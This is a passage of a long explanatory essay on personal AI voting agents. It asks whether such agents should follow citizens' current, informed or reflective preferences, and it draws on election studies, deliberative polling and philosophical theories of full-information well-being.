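This doesn't mean the agent may correct Ana's beliefs. Suppose a second measure would extend the rent cap to newly built flats, and Ana has never heard of it. Her agent knows that she wants lower rents overall and believes caps achieve this, so it can infer that she would vote yes, even though her belief is false. An agent that aimed at her informed preference would start from the same desire for lower rents, but it would replace the false belief and vote no.

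The water bonds are harder. Ana wants low bills but has no belief about whether refinancing would lower them, so her agent has to get one from the ballot title, the full text, or an independent study. Each of these goes further beyond what she knows now than the last, and they could lead to different votes. To stay close to current preferences, a designer could have the agent keep every belief Ana has, right or wrong, fill in only the missing ones, and list what it filled in. The agent would then vote yes on the extended cap and rely on outside facts only for the bonds. This respects a view she holds, though it looks inconsistent to defer to her mistakes and not to her ignorance.

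The inference also depends on a firm link between people's values and their votes. The political scientist Paul Goren found that, after correcting for measurement error, poorly informed citizens connect the two about as well as informed ones. Zaller objects that this correction also removes the ambivalence that he thinks makes their answers unstable. In the cases he re-analysed, the link was about 60% stronger among the best-informed third of citizens than among the least-informed third. If Zaller is right, inference is least reliable for poorly informed citizens, whose agents will have to use it most.

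Questions about values raise the same doubts as questions about policies. One standard survey question asks whether "strong government" or the free market should handle today's complex economic problems. Someone might think of insider trading one day and the budget deficit the next, and answer differently. An agent that asks about values in several ways, as the student who wanted an argument had Claude do, should get a steadier picture than one that asks once. It would still treat those values as fixed afterward, which critics of such agents object to for other reasons.

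### What citizens choose to tell their agents

Even a citizen with firm views may not share them all. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analyse this as a game between two people whose agents settle a joint decision. Each person has a position on a single scale, and each agent starts from the model's guess about people in general. On average, the position that an agent puts forward is

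λ(α) · θ + (1 − λ(α)) · μ

Here θ is the person's real position, μ is the model's starting guess, and α is how much the person reveals, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The weight λ rises with α, so the more the person reveals, the closer the agent's position gets to theirs. The joint decision is the average of the two agents' positions. Each person wants that decision to be close to their own position but also wants to avoid the effort of explaining themselves.

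Suppose the model guesses 0 for both Ana and her neighbour, but Ana's position is 2 and her neighbour's is 0. With the simple cost formula that Chen and colleagues use in their simulations, Ana does best by revealing about 63% of her preference, and her agent then argues for roughly 1.27. Her neighbour reveals nothing, because the guess already matches his position. Ana would also reveal nothing if her position were within 1 of the guess.

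When both people are on the same side of the model's guess, both reveal less because each can save effort by relying on the other's agent. When they are on opposite sides, each reveals more to stop the other from pulling the decision away. Nobody reveals everything, but this follows from the model's assumption that full disclosure takes infinite effort. Chen and colleagues deduced these results from assumptions about two people and one scale, and didn't observe anyone behaving this way.

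People in this model can stay silent but cannot lie, though under the same averaging rule they would often have a reason to lie. If Ana wants 60% of a budget spent on housing and her neighbour's agent submits 40%, she can get exactly 60% by telling her own agent 80%. In the shareholder scheme of Fulay and colleagues, where the fund can add up each investor's probability of a yes, an investor who leans slightly towards yes would gain influence by sounding certain. Testing an agent against a person's answers wouldn't reveal the exaggeration if the person also exaggerated in the test. A simple majority vote between yes and no removes this incentive, because Ana can't gain by misreporting which option she prefers.

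Citizens may still be tempted to tell their agents too little. A better-informed agent can noticeably shift a decision in a group of two, but in a city election one vote changes almost nothing, and answering the agent's questions takes just as long. Ana might reasonably answer five questions and stop. Her agent would then vote largely on the model's guess about people in general on anything those answers don't cover.

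## How differently would people vote if they knew more?

If people voted the same way after learning more, it wouldn't matter whether an agent copied their current preferences or their informed ones. Political scientists have estimated how much votes would change in two ways. Some compare well-informed voters with similar people who know less, and calculate how everyone would vote with full information. Others survey a random sample of people, give them information and time to discuss it, then survey them again.

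### Bartels's fully informed electorate

In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Larry Bartels tested two hopeful ideas about people who know little about politics. The first is that shortcuts, such as party labels and endorsements, let them vote as they would if they knew much more. The second is that, if shortcuts fail, their mistakes cancel out across a large electorate and leave the result unchanged.

He used surveys from the six US presidential elections between 1972 and 1992. They record how each person voted, along with characteristics such as age, income and race. The interviewers also rated how much each person knew about politics. Bartels fitted a model in which the effect of every characteristic depends on that rating. In simplified notation:

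P(votes Republican) = Φ[(1 − k)(a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …) + k(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)]

The x's are the voter's characteristics, and k is their knowledge, from 0 (none) to 1 (full information). The a's are the weights for someone who knows nothing, and the b's are the weights for someone fully informed. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the score in brackets into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 50% and a score of 1 becomes 84%. To estimate how people would vote with full information, Bartels kept their characteristics the same, set k to 1 for everybody, and recalculated the probabilities.

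Bartels's model allows information to make some people more Republican and others more Democratic. He thought this much more plausible than a simpler model in which information moves everyone towards the same party, because the same policies affect people differently.

In an invented example, half the voters in Ana's city rent and half own their homes, and everyone has a knowledge level of 0.4. Renters with no knowledge favor the rent cap, but informed renters oppose it because they have learned that it shrinks the supply of housing. Owners with no knowledge oppose the cap, but informed owners favor it because scarce housing raises the value of their homes.

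| | Score with no knowledge | Score with full knowledge | Chance of a yes now | Chance of a yes if informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 0.8 | −0.2 | 66% | 42% |
| Owners | −0.5 | 0.3 | 43% | 62% |

A renter's score today is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (−0.2), or 0.40, which gives a 66% chance of a yes. With full knowledge, the score is −0.2, which gives a 42% chance. The average voter's chance of a yes moves up or down by 21 percentage points, but support in the whole city falls only from 54% to 52%, because renters and owners move in opposite directions.

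Both hopeful ideas failed in the real surveys. The average voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what it would have been if they were fully informed. *How smart is the American voter?* describes people's actual choices as about halfway between fully informed votes and coin tosses. Many of the deviations cancelled out in the totals, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democratic candidates did almost two points better. A five-point shift from one candidate to the other changes the margin by ten points, which would have reversed plenty of elections. However, six elections are very little evidence for a pattern about incumbents.

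The ten points also set a minimum for how many votes would change. If 60 out of 100 similar people vote for a candidate now, and 50 would do so if informed, at least ten of them must switch. The number is higher if people switch in both directions, but the model can only estimate the net change. So if the model is right, an agent that followed informed preferences would have voted differently from its citizen at least one time in ten.

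### Policies and particular facts

Party labels help people who know little else choose between presidential candidates. Many ballot measures have no party label, so information could matter more there. Scott Althaus applied a method similar to Bartels's to policy questions from the same survey series, using the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies. In a 1998 article, he estimated how each person would answer with the highest level of political knowledge, then added up the answers. The estimated informed opinion was more progressive than actual opinion on some issues and more conservative on others.

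Althaus, who developed the argument in a 2003 book, attributed part of the distortion to the uneven spread of knowledge. Richer and better-educated Americans tend to know more about politics, so their survey answers are closer to their informed opinions than poor people's answers are to theirs. This is true even when the survey includes the right proportion of poor people. Similarly, if agents copied current preferences, some would serve their owners' goals much better than others, even if every copy were equally accurate.

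Neither method identifies what people need to know. Bartels relied on an interviewer's general impression, and knowledge quizzes typically ask which party controls Congress or what job a politician holds. Ana could answer all of these correctly and still not know how a rent cap affects construction. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Gilens (2001) studied facts about particular policies, such as whether crime is rising or falling and how much of the federal budget goes to foreign aid. He found that not knowing these facts leads many Americans to hold political views they wouldn't otherwise hold, and that general knowledge scores don't adequately capture this effect.

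Gilens also found that these facts had the largest effect on people who already knew a lot about politics. They seem to be better at connecting a new fact to a policy. The statistical method treats these people as fully informed. If one more relevant fact would change their minds, they aren't fully informed, and Bartels may have underestimated how many votes would change.

### Are informed voters just different people?

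People don't acquire political knowledge at random. Those who follow politics closely may differ from their neighbours in ways surveys don't record, and their opinions may be why they know so much. A renter who cares intensely about evictions might join a tenants' union and learn a lot about housing law. In a statistical model, her knowledge would appear to cause opinions she held before she acquired it.

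Bartels's method may not identify Ana's informed preference because it doesn't hold her values fixed. It predicts a voter's informed choice from the choices of well-informed people with similar social characteristics. If well-informed renters of Ana's age and income care more about economic growth than she does, the prediction will reflect their priorities as well as their knowledge. A researcher could also match people on ideology or party loyalty. But learning about politics can change someone's party, so a model that held party fixed would miss part of the effect of information.

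Bartels observed in 2005 that better-informed people were much more likely to oppose George W. Bush's 2001 tax cuts, and concluded that the strong support for the cuts was "entirely attributable to simple ignorance." Other political scientists reanalysed the same survey and found that among conservatives and among Republicans, better-informed people supported the cuts more. An agent that applied the overall pattern to a conservative citizen would have moved her vote in the wrong direction. Bartels's own 1996 argument that information affects different people differently is a good reason to avoid this mistake.

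Experiments are the best reply to the worry about unmeasured differences. Gilens gave policy facts to randomly chosen respondents, so they didn't differ systematically from the other respondents, and the facts still changed their answers. This shows that information can change political views, but it doesn't confirm the size of Bartels's estimates, because knowing one fact about foreign aid is very different from being fully informed about a presidential election.

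General knowledge scores also have some value, because someone who can name the Speaker of the House is probably more likely to know about housing supply too. Such a rough indicator may be good enough for estimating how a whole electorate would change. It is much less useful for estimating how one person would change, since two renters with the same characteristics get the same prediction even if only one is mistaken about rent caps.

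### A weekend in Dallas

A deliberative poll avoids some of these problems by informing real people. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, then send them briefing materials that people with opposing views have checked for accuracy and balance. Participants meet in small groups with trained moderators, who take them through the arguments for and against each proposal. The groups agree on questions for panels of competing experts. At the end, everyone fills in the original questionnaire again, in private. There is no group vote, and nobody has to reach a consensus.

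*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of America in One Room, a deliberative poll of 526 registered voters from across the United States, held in Dallas in September 2019. Over a long weekend, groups of about 13 discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the event. A control group of 844 voters answered essentially the same questions twice without being briefed or joining discussions, and their average opinions barely changed.

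Some of the participants' opinions changed enormously:

| Proposal | Party | In favour before | In favour after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return legally | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Keep protections for immigrants brought to the country illegally as children | Republicans | 36% | 61% |
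| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | Republicans | 69% | 48% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Enrol everyone in a more generous Medicare | Democrats | 70% | 56% |

These are among the most dramatic results. Fishkin and colleagues concentrate on 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties, and opinions on many of them moved very little. For instance, the parties' average positions on taxing capital gains like wages barely changed. Across all 26, the average Democratic position moved by about 0.7 points on the scale and the average Republican position by about 1.1.

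Averages that cross the midpoint are more relevant to a yes-or-no vote. Of the 52 averages, one for each party on each of 26 proposals, nine changed sides, and eight of those were Republican. So an agent that followed the average view of its citizen's party would have changed about a third of its votes for a Republican by Sunday afternoon, but only one in 26 for a Democrat. Individual participants must have changed sides more often, because moves in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

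The parties also moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reuses four American deliberative polls to assess the influence of language models. In those polls, the gap between the parties' averages shrank by 0.31 points across a wider set of 65 proposals, compared with about 0.9 on the polarised proposals in Dallas. The smaller change makes sense because the Dallas analysis selected proposals where the parties had the most room to converge.

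Later editions were held online. One on climate and energy in 2021 had over 900 participants, and another on democratic reform in 2023 had 582, according to *America in One Room*, a page by NORC, the research organisation that recruited the participants. After the 2023 edition, dissatisfaction with American democracy fell by 18 points to 54%, and by 31 points among Republicans, according to Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues*.

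### Ten months later

Most of the changes from Dallas didn't last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average fell from 4.34 before the weekend to 3.17 at the end, then rose to 4.01 by July 2020. On the economy, participants moved to the right, from 4.26 to 4.79, and then returned to 4.34. Measured against the control group, the effect on these scores seems to have disappeared in the long term.

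Fishkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for a poll meant to find out what people think when the arguments are fresh. Memories fade, and the participants had gone home to their usual news sources in the middle of a bitter election campaign. This is reasonable, but a personal voting agent would still have to decide which view to follow. Suppose Ana attends a similar weekend in September, turns against the rent cap, and supports it again by the following July. If she has forgotten the evidence, her September view is a better guide to her informed preference. But if she only went along with a friendly group and later thought better of it, her July view is the better guide. The follow-up survey can't distinguish these explanations, since people who forgot and people who reconsidered would give the same answers.

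However, the participants do seem to have differed from the control group in how they planned to vote for president. In October 2020, 59.5% of the participants who answered the survey intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 points. In the control group, the gap was under four points. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely, knew more about politics ten months later, and were more likely to think their opinions worth listening to.

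However, the groups were already different before the weekend. The share of people with no education beyond high school was 11 percentage points higher in the control group, which also had a slightly larger share of Republicans. The control group was also 0.33 points more conservative on the policy score, a bigger difference than the 0.27 points the participants' average moved during the weekend. Fishkin and colleagues show that these differences stayed about the same as people dropped out of the study. That rules out uneven dropout as an explanation for the gap in voting, but it doesn't rule out the initial differences.

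They also adjusted for many of the initial differences and estimated that the shift in policy views over the weekend raised the probability of voting for Biden by about two percentage points overall, and by five or six among people in the middle of the policy scale. These effects are plausible, but most of the raw gap shouldn't count as evidence of how informed people would vote.

### Information or the other people in the room?

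Even where participants clearly changed their minds, information may not have been the reason. They heard new facts, but they also spent a weekend with a dozen strangers, told one another about their lives, and perhaps wanted to be agreeable. Many knew undocumented immigrants personally, and their stories became part of the discussions. Someone who changes her vote after hearing such a story may have learned how the law works in practice, or she may have come to care more about the people it affects. The second change belongs to reflective preference.

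Fishkin and colleagues offer several replies to the charge that participants simply conformed. The final questionnaires were confidential and the groups never took a vote, so people could disagree without others noticing. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. Some of the results also seem inconsistent with conformity. Both Democrats and Republicans became more favourable to the Trans-Pacific Partnership, and both turned further against bonds for newborns. If people had just drifted towards the middle of their group, the two parties should have met between their starting positions.

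A newer analysis gives a mixed answer. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, examined two international deliberative polls on technology policy, held online in 2022 and 2023. They measured how far people swapped places in the ranking from strongest opponent to strongest supporter. Their measure, Kendall's τ, considers every pair of participants and, leaving ties aside, is

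τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

This measure equals 1 when everyone keeps their place relative to the others, even if the whole group has moved towards yes or towards the middle. It was lower among participants than in the control group on 97% of questions in one poll and 93% in the other, so deliberation did more than move everyone's opinions in the same direction or closer together. The comparison with controls takes into account the instability that Jenke and King found.

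But Goyal and colleagues also found signs that the group influenced people. They had a language model classify 6,232 statements from discussions in a 2021 poll of 617 participants, organised with American colleges. The more support people voiced for a proposal in a group, the more the group moved towards it. The link was only slightly weaker for members who hadn't spoken on the topic. It was stronger when speakers gave reasons and examples, but not when they brought up something new.

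This makes simple conformity less likely, since people who only wanted to fit in wouldn't need good reasons. It also suggests that new information wasn't the main influence. The evidence is tentative, because the poll had no control group and the researchers counted a statement as new only if nobody had made the point earlier in that discussion. That measure leaves out what participants learned beforehand from the briefing materials, which could have been a great deal. Still, if the group matters, Ana might oppose the rent cap after talking with one group and favour it after talking with another. She would then have several possible reflective preferences, and an agent would have to choose among them.

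Some earlier deliberative polls had separate groups that received only the information. According to Fishkin and colleagues, those people changed their opinions little or not at all. Gilens's respondents did change their answers after reading a single fact, but the two results may be compatible. Gilens chose facts that many people get wrong and that are obviously relevant to the question. A balanced briefing contains arguments on both sides, some of which cancel out, and people may not read it carefully unless they expect to discuss it.

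This means a neutral booklet about housing policy might not change Ana's vote, while one good study on housing supply could reverse it. It also means deliberative polls are better evidence about reflective preferences than about informed ones. Much of the change in Dallas might not have happened if the organisers had sent everyone the same materials and asked them to vote at home.

### How many votes would change?

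For presidential elections, Bartels's estimate of at least one vote in ten is a reasonable starting point. It could be too high if informed voters differ from others in their values, or too low if even the best-informed people in his surveys lacked important facts. Votes on policy would probably change more often, especially when a measure is unfamiliar and doesn't divide the parties clearly. The large swings on the trade agreement and the bonds for newborns suggest this, but they followed a weekend of discussion, so they don't measure the effect of information alone.

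One vote in ten is also less than the noise in Jenke and King's surveys, where 23% of respondents contradicted themselves. If an agent's informed vote differs from what its citizen said last week, the developer can't assume that information explains the difference. The developer would need to compare the agent's votes with the answers of people who were just asked the same question again.

Random errors, however, narrow the margin without changing the winner, at least in a large electorate. Suppose 60% of an informed electorate would vote yes, but half the voters toss coins instead. The coin-tossers split evenly, so the yes vote falls to 55% and yes still wins. Errors that lean in one direction can change the winner, and Bartels found that voters' errors only partly cancelled out, leaving a lean towards incumbents.

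In Dallas, some of the cancelling happened between issues. Participants moved left on immigration and right on the economy, so their overall policy score changed by only 0.27 points. In an election between two candidates, these shifts can offset each other. But a city votes on each ballot measure separately, so an informed vote on immigration doesn't make up for an uninformed one on taxes. When both parties move the same way on a proposal, as they did on bonds for newborns, their shifts don't cancel.

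If Ana switched her agent from her current preferences to her informed ones, most of its votes might therefore stay the same. If everyone in her city switched, the few votes that changed could decide a close measure, which is why some theorists want to give informed preferences more weight in elections.

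## What counts as being fully informed, and who decides?

Bartels used interviewers' impressions to judge how much voters knew. Fishkin's organisers gave people a booklet, a panel of experts and a weekend of discussion. Someone who builds an agent to follow Ana's informed preference also has to define what the informed Ana knows, and on some ballot measures that definition will determine her vote.

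Philosophers have worked on a similar question since the nineteenth century, while trying to explain what makes something good for a person. Many answered that it is whatever she would want if she were fully informed. Their critics found most of the ways this definition can go wrong.

### Brandt's vivid facts and Railton's adviser

The simplest theory of this kind equates a person's good with whatever she wants. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, rejects it with the example of someone who wants a strong drug because he doesn't know its long-term effects. Full-information theories deal with such cases by counting only the desires a person would have if fully informed. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, credits John Stuart Mill with helping to inspire this approach, and lists Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton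 among those who developed or endorsed it.

Brandt turned the idea into a procedure in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible, at times when they could affect what she wants. Brandt called this "cognitive psychotherapy" and considered a desire rational if it would survive the process. He limited the facts to those available from the science and public evidence of the person's own day. He also ruled out pressure, such as loaded language or appeals to somebody's prestige. The procedure is almost specific enough to program, since it covers both where the facts come from and how to present them.

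Someone with full information may need different things from someone without it. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer crazy88 and a co-author, gives the example of a person who wants to see a film. He should look up when it starts, but his fully informed self would not want to, because he would already know. Railton's 1986 solution was to treat the informed self as an adviser. On his account, a person's good is what her informed self would want her to want, after considering her actual situation and reasoning without mistakes.

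Suppose Ana's city votes on whether to make landlords publish the past rents and repairs of every flat, with a small tax to pay for the register. A fully informed Ana already knows every flat's history, so the register would be useless to her and she would still pay the tax. If we count only what she wants for herself, she votes no. Railton would have her consider the actual Ana, who is about to look for a flat and knows none of this. The fully informed Ana would want the actual Ana to vote yes.

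Much of the problem comes from requiring Ana to be fully informed, so a builder could also avoid it by having the agent imagine an Ana who knows less. If she had only read a good study of such registers, she would realise that she will know little about particular flats next spring, and she would vote yes without any adviser.

Railton's version also has a gap. The informed self needs a standard for choosing what to want for Ana, and Shemmer points out that Railton doesn't supply one. People want things for others for many reasons. Shemmer imagines a man who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, which would suit the man but not necessarily the neighbour. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would close the gap, but benevolence means caring about Ana's good, which is what Railton set out to define. This circularity matters less to a programmer, who can write down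 a standard, but the agent then advises Ana by the programmer's standard.

Brandt and Railton defined a person's good in terms of her informed desires, but a designer should keep the two separate. On their theories, something is in Ana's best interests only if a fully informed Ana would want it for her. Her informed vote still might not serve her interests, because she may cast it for her neighbours' sake. Sobel notes that these theories have traditionally counted only some of a person's informed desires towards her own good, partly to allow for self-sacrifice. An agent that follows Ana's informed preference has to count all of them.

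### Yudkowsky on when to stop

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal for a superintelligent AI acting for all humanity, a much larger job than voting on rents. But the better-informed shareholder agents that Fulay and colleagues hope for use his idea, and he gives unusually practical advice on how far to take it.

In Yudkowsky's basic example, Fred wants a diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Ana's yes to the rent cap resembles Fred's request for box A.

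Yudkowsky then goes much further, defining humanity's extrapolated volition as what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together. In another example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. That decision depends on what kind of person Fred wants to be, whereas the diamond example only required knowing which box held the diamond.

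Three measures, which Yudkowsky calls ad hoc, describe how far an extrapolation has gone and how much to trust it. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. Ana's volition has high spread if her vote depends on which neighbours she happens to talk to. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Ana's volition is muddled if she would complain about her rent without a rent cap and about the shortage of flats with one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to her present self. At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before she agreed, and at a long distance, she would find the result incomprehensible.

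Ana's informed no is a short distance from her current preference, provided she trusts the evidence. Her reflective yes is probably a medium distance away, because it took weeks of discussion.

Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life, a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He didn't apply this rule to a superintelligence, but a voting agent seems closer to the helpful person, because its predictions are unreliable and it can usually send Ana a message. When spread and muddle are high, he also wanted a young AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. A voting agent could ask Ana or leave that line of the ballot blank.

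Another of Yudkowsky's rules is harder to apply to a ballot. He wanted extrapolated wishes to block an action more easily than they could require one, because a distant and uncertain self is more trustworthy when it warns than when it demands. If the agent followed this rule by favouring no votes, the effect of its caution would depend on how officials had phrased the question. A no vote would block a new rent cap, but it would keep an existing one if the measure were a repeal.

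### One set of facts, thousands of briefings

J. David Velleman (1988) argued that Brandt's procedure has no single result. People can represent the same fact in words or pictures, or in the vocabulary of different theories, and the representation affects what they want. So what Ana would want after vividly considering the facts depends on how someone chooses to present them.

Suppose a city has 80,000 rented flats and a rent cap would remove 5% of them. A briefing could describe this as a 5% fall in supply, or as 4,000 households with nowhere to live. Both are accurate if each flat houses one household that couldn't find another home, but the second is more likely to change a vote. Five relevant facts can be presented in 120 orders, and if each fact also has three fair wordings, there are 29,160 possible briefings.

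Telling the agent to use the best briefing doesn't help if "best" means the one that leads to the right vote, because the builder would already have to know the right vote. A more promising reply is that most differences between briefings may not matter. An agent could simulate Ana's response to a hundred fair briefings. If 97 led to a no, Velleman's problem would remain in principle but make little difference to this vote. If only 55 did, the result would depend much more on the choice of briefing, so the agent should ask her.

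A language model can run this test easily, but the result could be falsely reassuring. In Jenke and King's surveys, the people Claude simulated were steadier than real people. A simulated Ana might vote no after nearly every briefing because the model is consistent, even if the real Ana's vote would have depended on which briefing she read.

### Can one person appreciate everything?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable. Some experiences can't be understood from a description, and having one can make another impossible. In a later article, Sobel recalls his example of a first kiss. Nobody could find out what each of their possible first kisses would be like by trying them all, because only one would be a first kiss.

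One proposed solution is to let the informed self live each possible life, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. According to crazy88 and the co-author, Sobel replied that remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it, and that the process might drive a person mad. He also saw a problem of "too many voices". Ana's informed self at thirty may disagree with her informed self at sixty, and choosing between them would be arbitrary.

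Connie Rosati (1995) made a related argument, which Norlin (1995) illustrates in a review of her article with the choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of deliberate obtuseness. To appreciate either life, a person has to have a certain kind of character. An adviser who could appreciate both would have no character of her own from which to prefer one. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and that her arguments don't affect a theory that requires people to know everything they are capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know.

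These objections shouldn't worry a builder much for most ballot measures. Ana can understand how a rent cap affects supply without living several lives. But to vote on assisted dying, a healthy voter may have to judge what life with a severe illness is like, and people who have that illness may judge it quite differently. Knowing their views would help her, but it wouldn't give her the experience. On such measures, an agent should be much less confident that there is an informed preference to predict.

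A builder also doesn't need a theory that works in every case. As crazy88 and the co-author point out, a definition of a person's good must always give a plausible answer, but a method for estimating what she values can be useful even if it sometimes fails. They suggest simulating a parliament of many versions of a person, developed from different starting times and along different paths, that vote and trade with one another. This offers an answer to the problem of too many voices, but a commenter on the post asked why a parliament should settle disagreements within one person when few people think it finally settles those between people. The builder would also have to decide which versions to include.

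In the comments, Yudkowsky suggested the simpler approach of separating a person's basic values from her beliefs about the world, replacing those beliefs with more accurate ones, and running her decision again. He wouldn't give a future self's feelings direct control, either. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give it to him.

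This is very close to informed preference as a voting agent would use it. He acknowledges, however, that an accurate model of how a person decides would be messy, and that extracting consistent values from it isn't trivial. If Ana says that rent caps are fair, she may be expressing a basic value, or she may mean that they help poor tenants, which is partly a factual belief. An agent that treats her statement as a basic value will never correct that belief if it is wrong.

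### Why should Ana listen to her informed self?

Rosati also questions whether a person's better-informed self has authority over her. In Norlin's analogy, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of herself who loves chocolate wants her to. Similarly, Ana might accept that a better-informed Ana would vote differently but reply that this person isn't really her.

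Rosati herself wasn't sure how much this proves. According to Shemmer, she allowed that an informed viewpoint can have authority as long as it addresses the concerns that made a person seek it. In another reply, Beaulieu (1997) counts a person's ideals among her current motives. If Ana wants to become more open-minded, advice from a more open-minded Ana addresses something she already wants.

Shemmer's example of a religious conversion shows a limit to this authority. Suppose a man's fully informed self converts to a religion. His information permits the conversion but doesn't require it. The informed self now wants the actual self to convert too, but it would be unreasonable for the actual self to do so just for that reason. Shemmer proposes as a minimum that the informed self should be able to justify his advice, at least to someone the actual self has good reason to trust.

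A stricter version of this rule would let a voting agent depart from Ana's current preference only if it could name a fact that, together with values she already holds, supports the other vote. Evidence about housing supply would qualify because she wants lower rents. Suppose instead the agent predicts that she would turn against the meat industry and support a meat tax if she watched films of slaughterhouses. If she already knows what happens there and has never objected, no new fact connects her values to that vote. The agent then could not vote for the tax on her behalf, even if it had correctly predicted how she would change.

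### Why correct preferences at all?

David Enoch asked in "Why Idealize?" (2005) why anyone who thinks preferences matter should replace them with different ones. In Sobel's summary, Enoch compares this to checking a watch's battery, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right and there would be no reason to check. Similarly, if something is good for Ana because she wants it, there seems to be nothing to correct. If informed wants are better because they are more accurate, there must be some independent truth for them to be accurate about.

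A voting agent should copy Ana's vote if it counts because it is hers. But if informed votes matter because they lead to better laws, the agent could look for the better law directly, without simulating Ana.

Sobel replies that information makes a desire more truly a desire for its object. When researchers test which ice cream someone likes best, they let her clean her palate and they vary the order of the flavours. They do this so that she responds to how each ice cream really tastes, not to steer her towards a flavour they already knew to be correct. Ana likewise supports a cap that lowers rents. The cap on the ballot wouldn't do that and would shrink supply, so her support isn't really for it. Enoch answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and the disagreement remains unsettled.

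An agent can avoid part of the dispute. Sobel describes an approach by Donald Hubin that relies only on what people actually want for its own sake, and uses information to find ways of getting it. Ana wants lower rents, so her agent can vote against the cap without appealing to a hypothetical desire. Enoch would ask why her wish for lower rents should take priority over her wish for the cap. Here Ana has answered that question by telling her agent that she supports the cap in order to lower rents.

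That answer justifies correcting beliefs about a measure's effects. It gives much weaker support to an agent that predicts new values, since Ana may never have said anything that puts the values she would acquire ahead of her present ones. Enoch's question still needs a good answer for that kind of agent.

### What a builder has to choose

The word "informed" covers changes that range from correcting one mistake to improving Ana's morals:

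| What the agent changes | An example | The disputed judgment |
|---|---|---|
| One false belief | Ana learns that the cap would shrink supply | How strong the evidence has to be |
| Missing facts | She learns what refinancing the water bonds would cost | Which facts matter, and whose figures to use |
| Attention | She thinks about renters who haven't arrived yet | What to emphasise, in what order and words |
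| Reasoning | She notices that two of her opinions conflict | Which opinion to give up, and how long to think |
| Company | She discusses the cap with tenants and landlords | Who takes part |
| Character | She votes as the less resentful person she hopes to be | Which of her desires represent her |
| Morality | She gives strangers' interests as much weight as her own, though she doesn't want to | Whose moral standard to apply |

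A citizen's informed preference is what she would prefer if someone corrected her mistaken beliefs and gave her the facts she lacks. If the voting agent also allows for new reasoning, different companions or a change in character to alter what she cares about, it is predicting her reflective preference. If it morally improves her preferences against her wishes, the result is neither her informed preference nor her reflective one. It also isn't a judgment about her best interests, because the morally better vote could be bad for her.

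Going further down the table doesn't steadily bring the agent closer to what Ana wants. Her vote on the rent cap changes and then changes back, so builders who stop at different rows can get different votes.

Disputes also start at the top. With a real measure, the agent would have a forecast rather than a known fact. Suppose that if the cap works, rents fall by 5%, and if it backfires, they rise by 3%. With probability p that it backfires, the expected change in rents is

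3p − 5(1 − p) = 8p − 5

which is zero when p is 62.5%. If Ana cares only about average rents, an agent that accepts a 60% estimate should vote yes, and one that accepts 70% should vote no. Competent economists could easily differ by that much. The builder has to choose a source, or have the agent report that the evidence doesn't settle the vote.

The agent can vary the order of the facts and see whether the vote changes. Deciding how long the imagined Ana should study is harder. Fishkin's events lasted a weekend, but a simulation has no natural end. Yudkowsky's idea of distance suggests stopping while the actual Ana would still readily accept the explanation. This may leave out some things a more patient person would learn, but the actual Ana can still check the result.

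The builder then has to decide whether her values may change. Yudkowsky would count only the desires that people would want an extrapolation to include. An agent could ask Ana which of hers to include. She might want it to discount her anger at her landlord but not her loyalty to her neighbourhood. If she gives no instruction, keeping her stated values fixed is the safer default, because she can more easily spot a wrong guess about a fact than one about how her values would change.

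### Andy Hall rebuilds a proxy adviser

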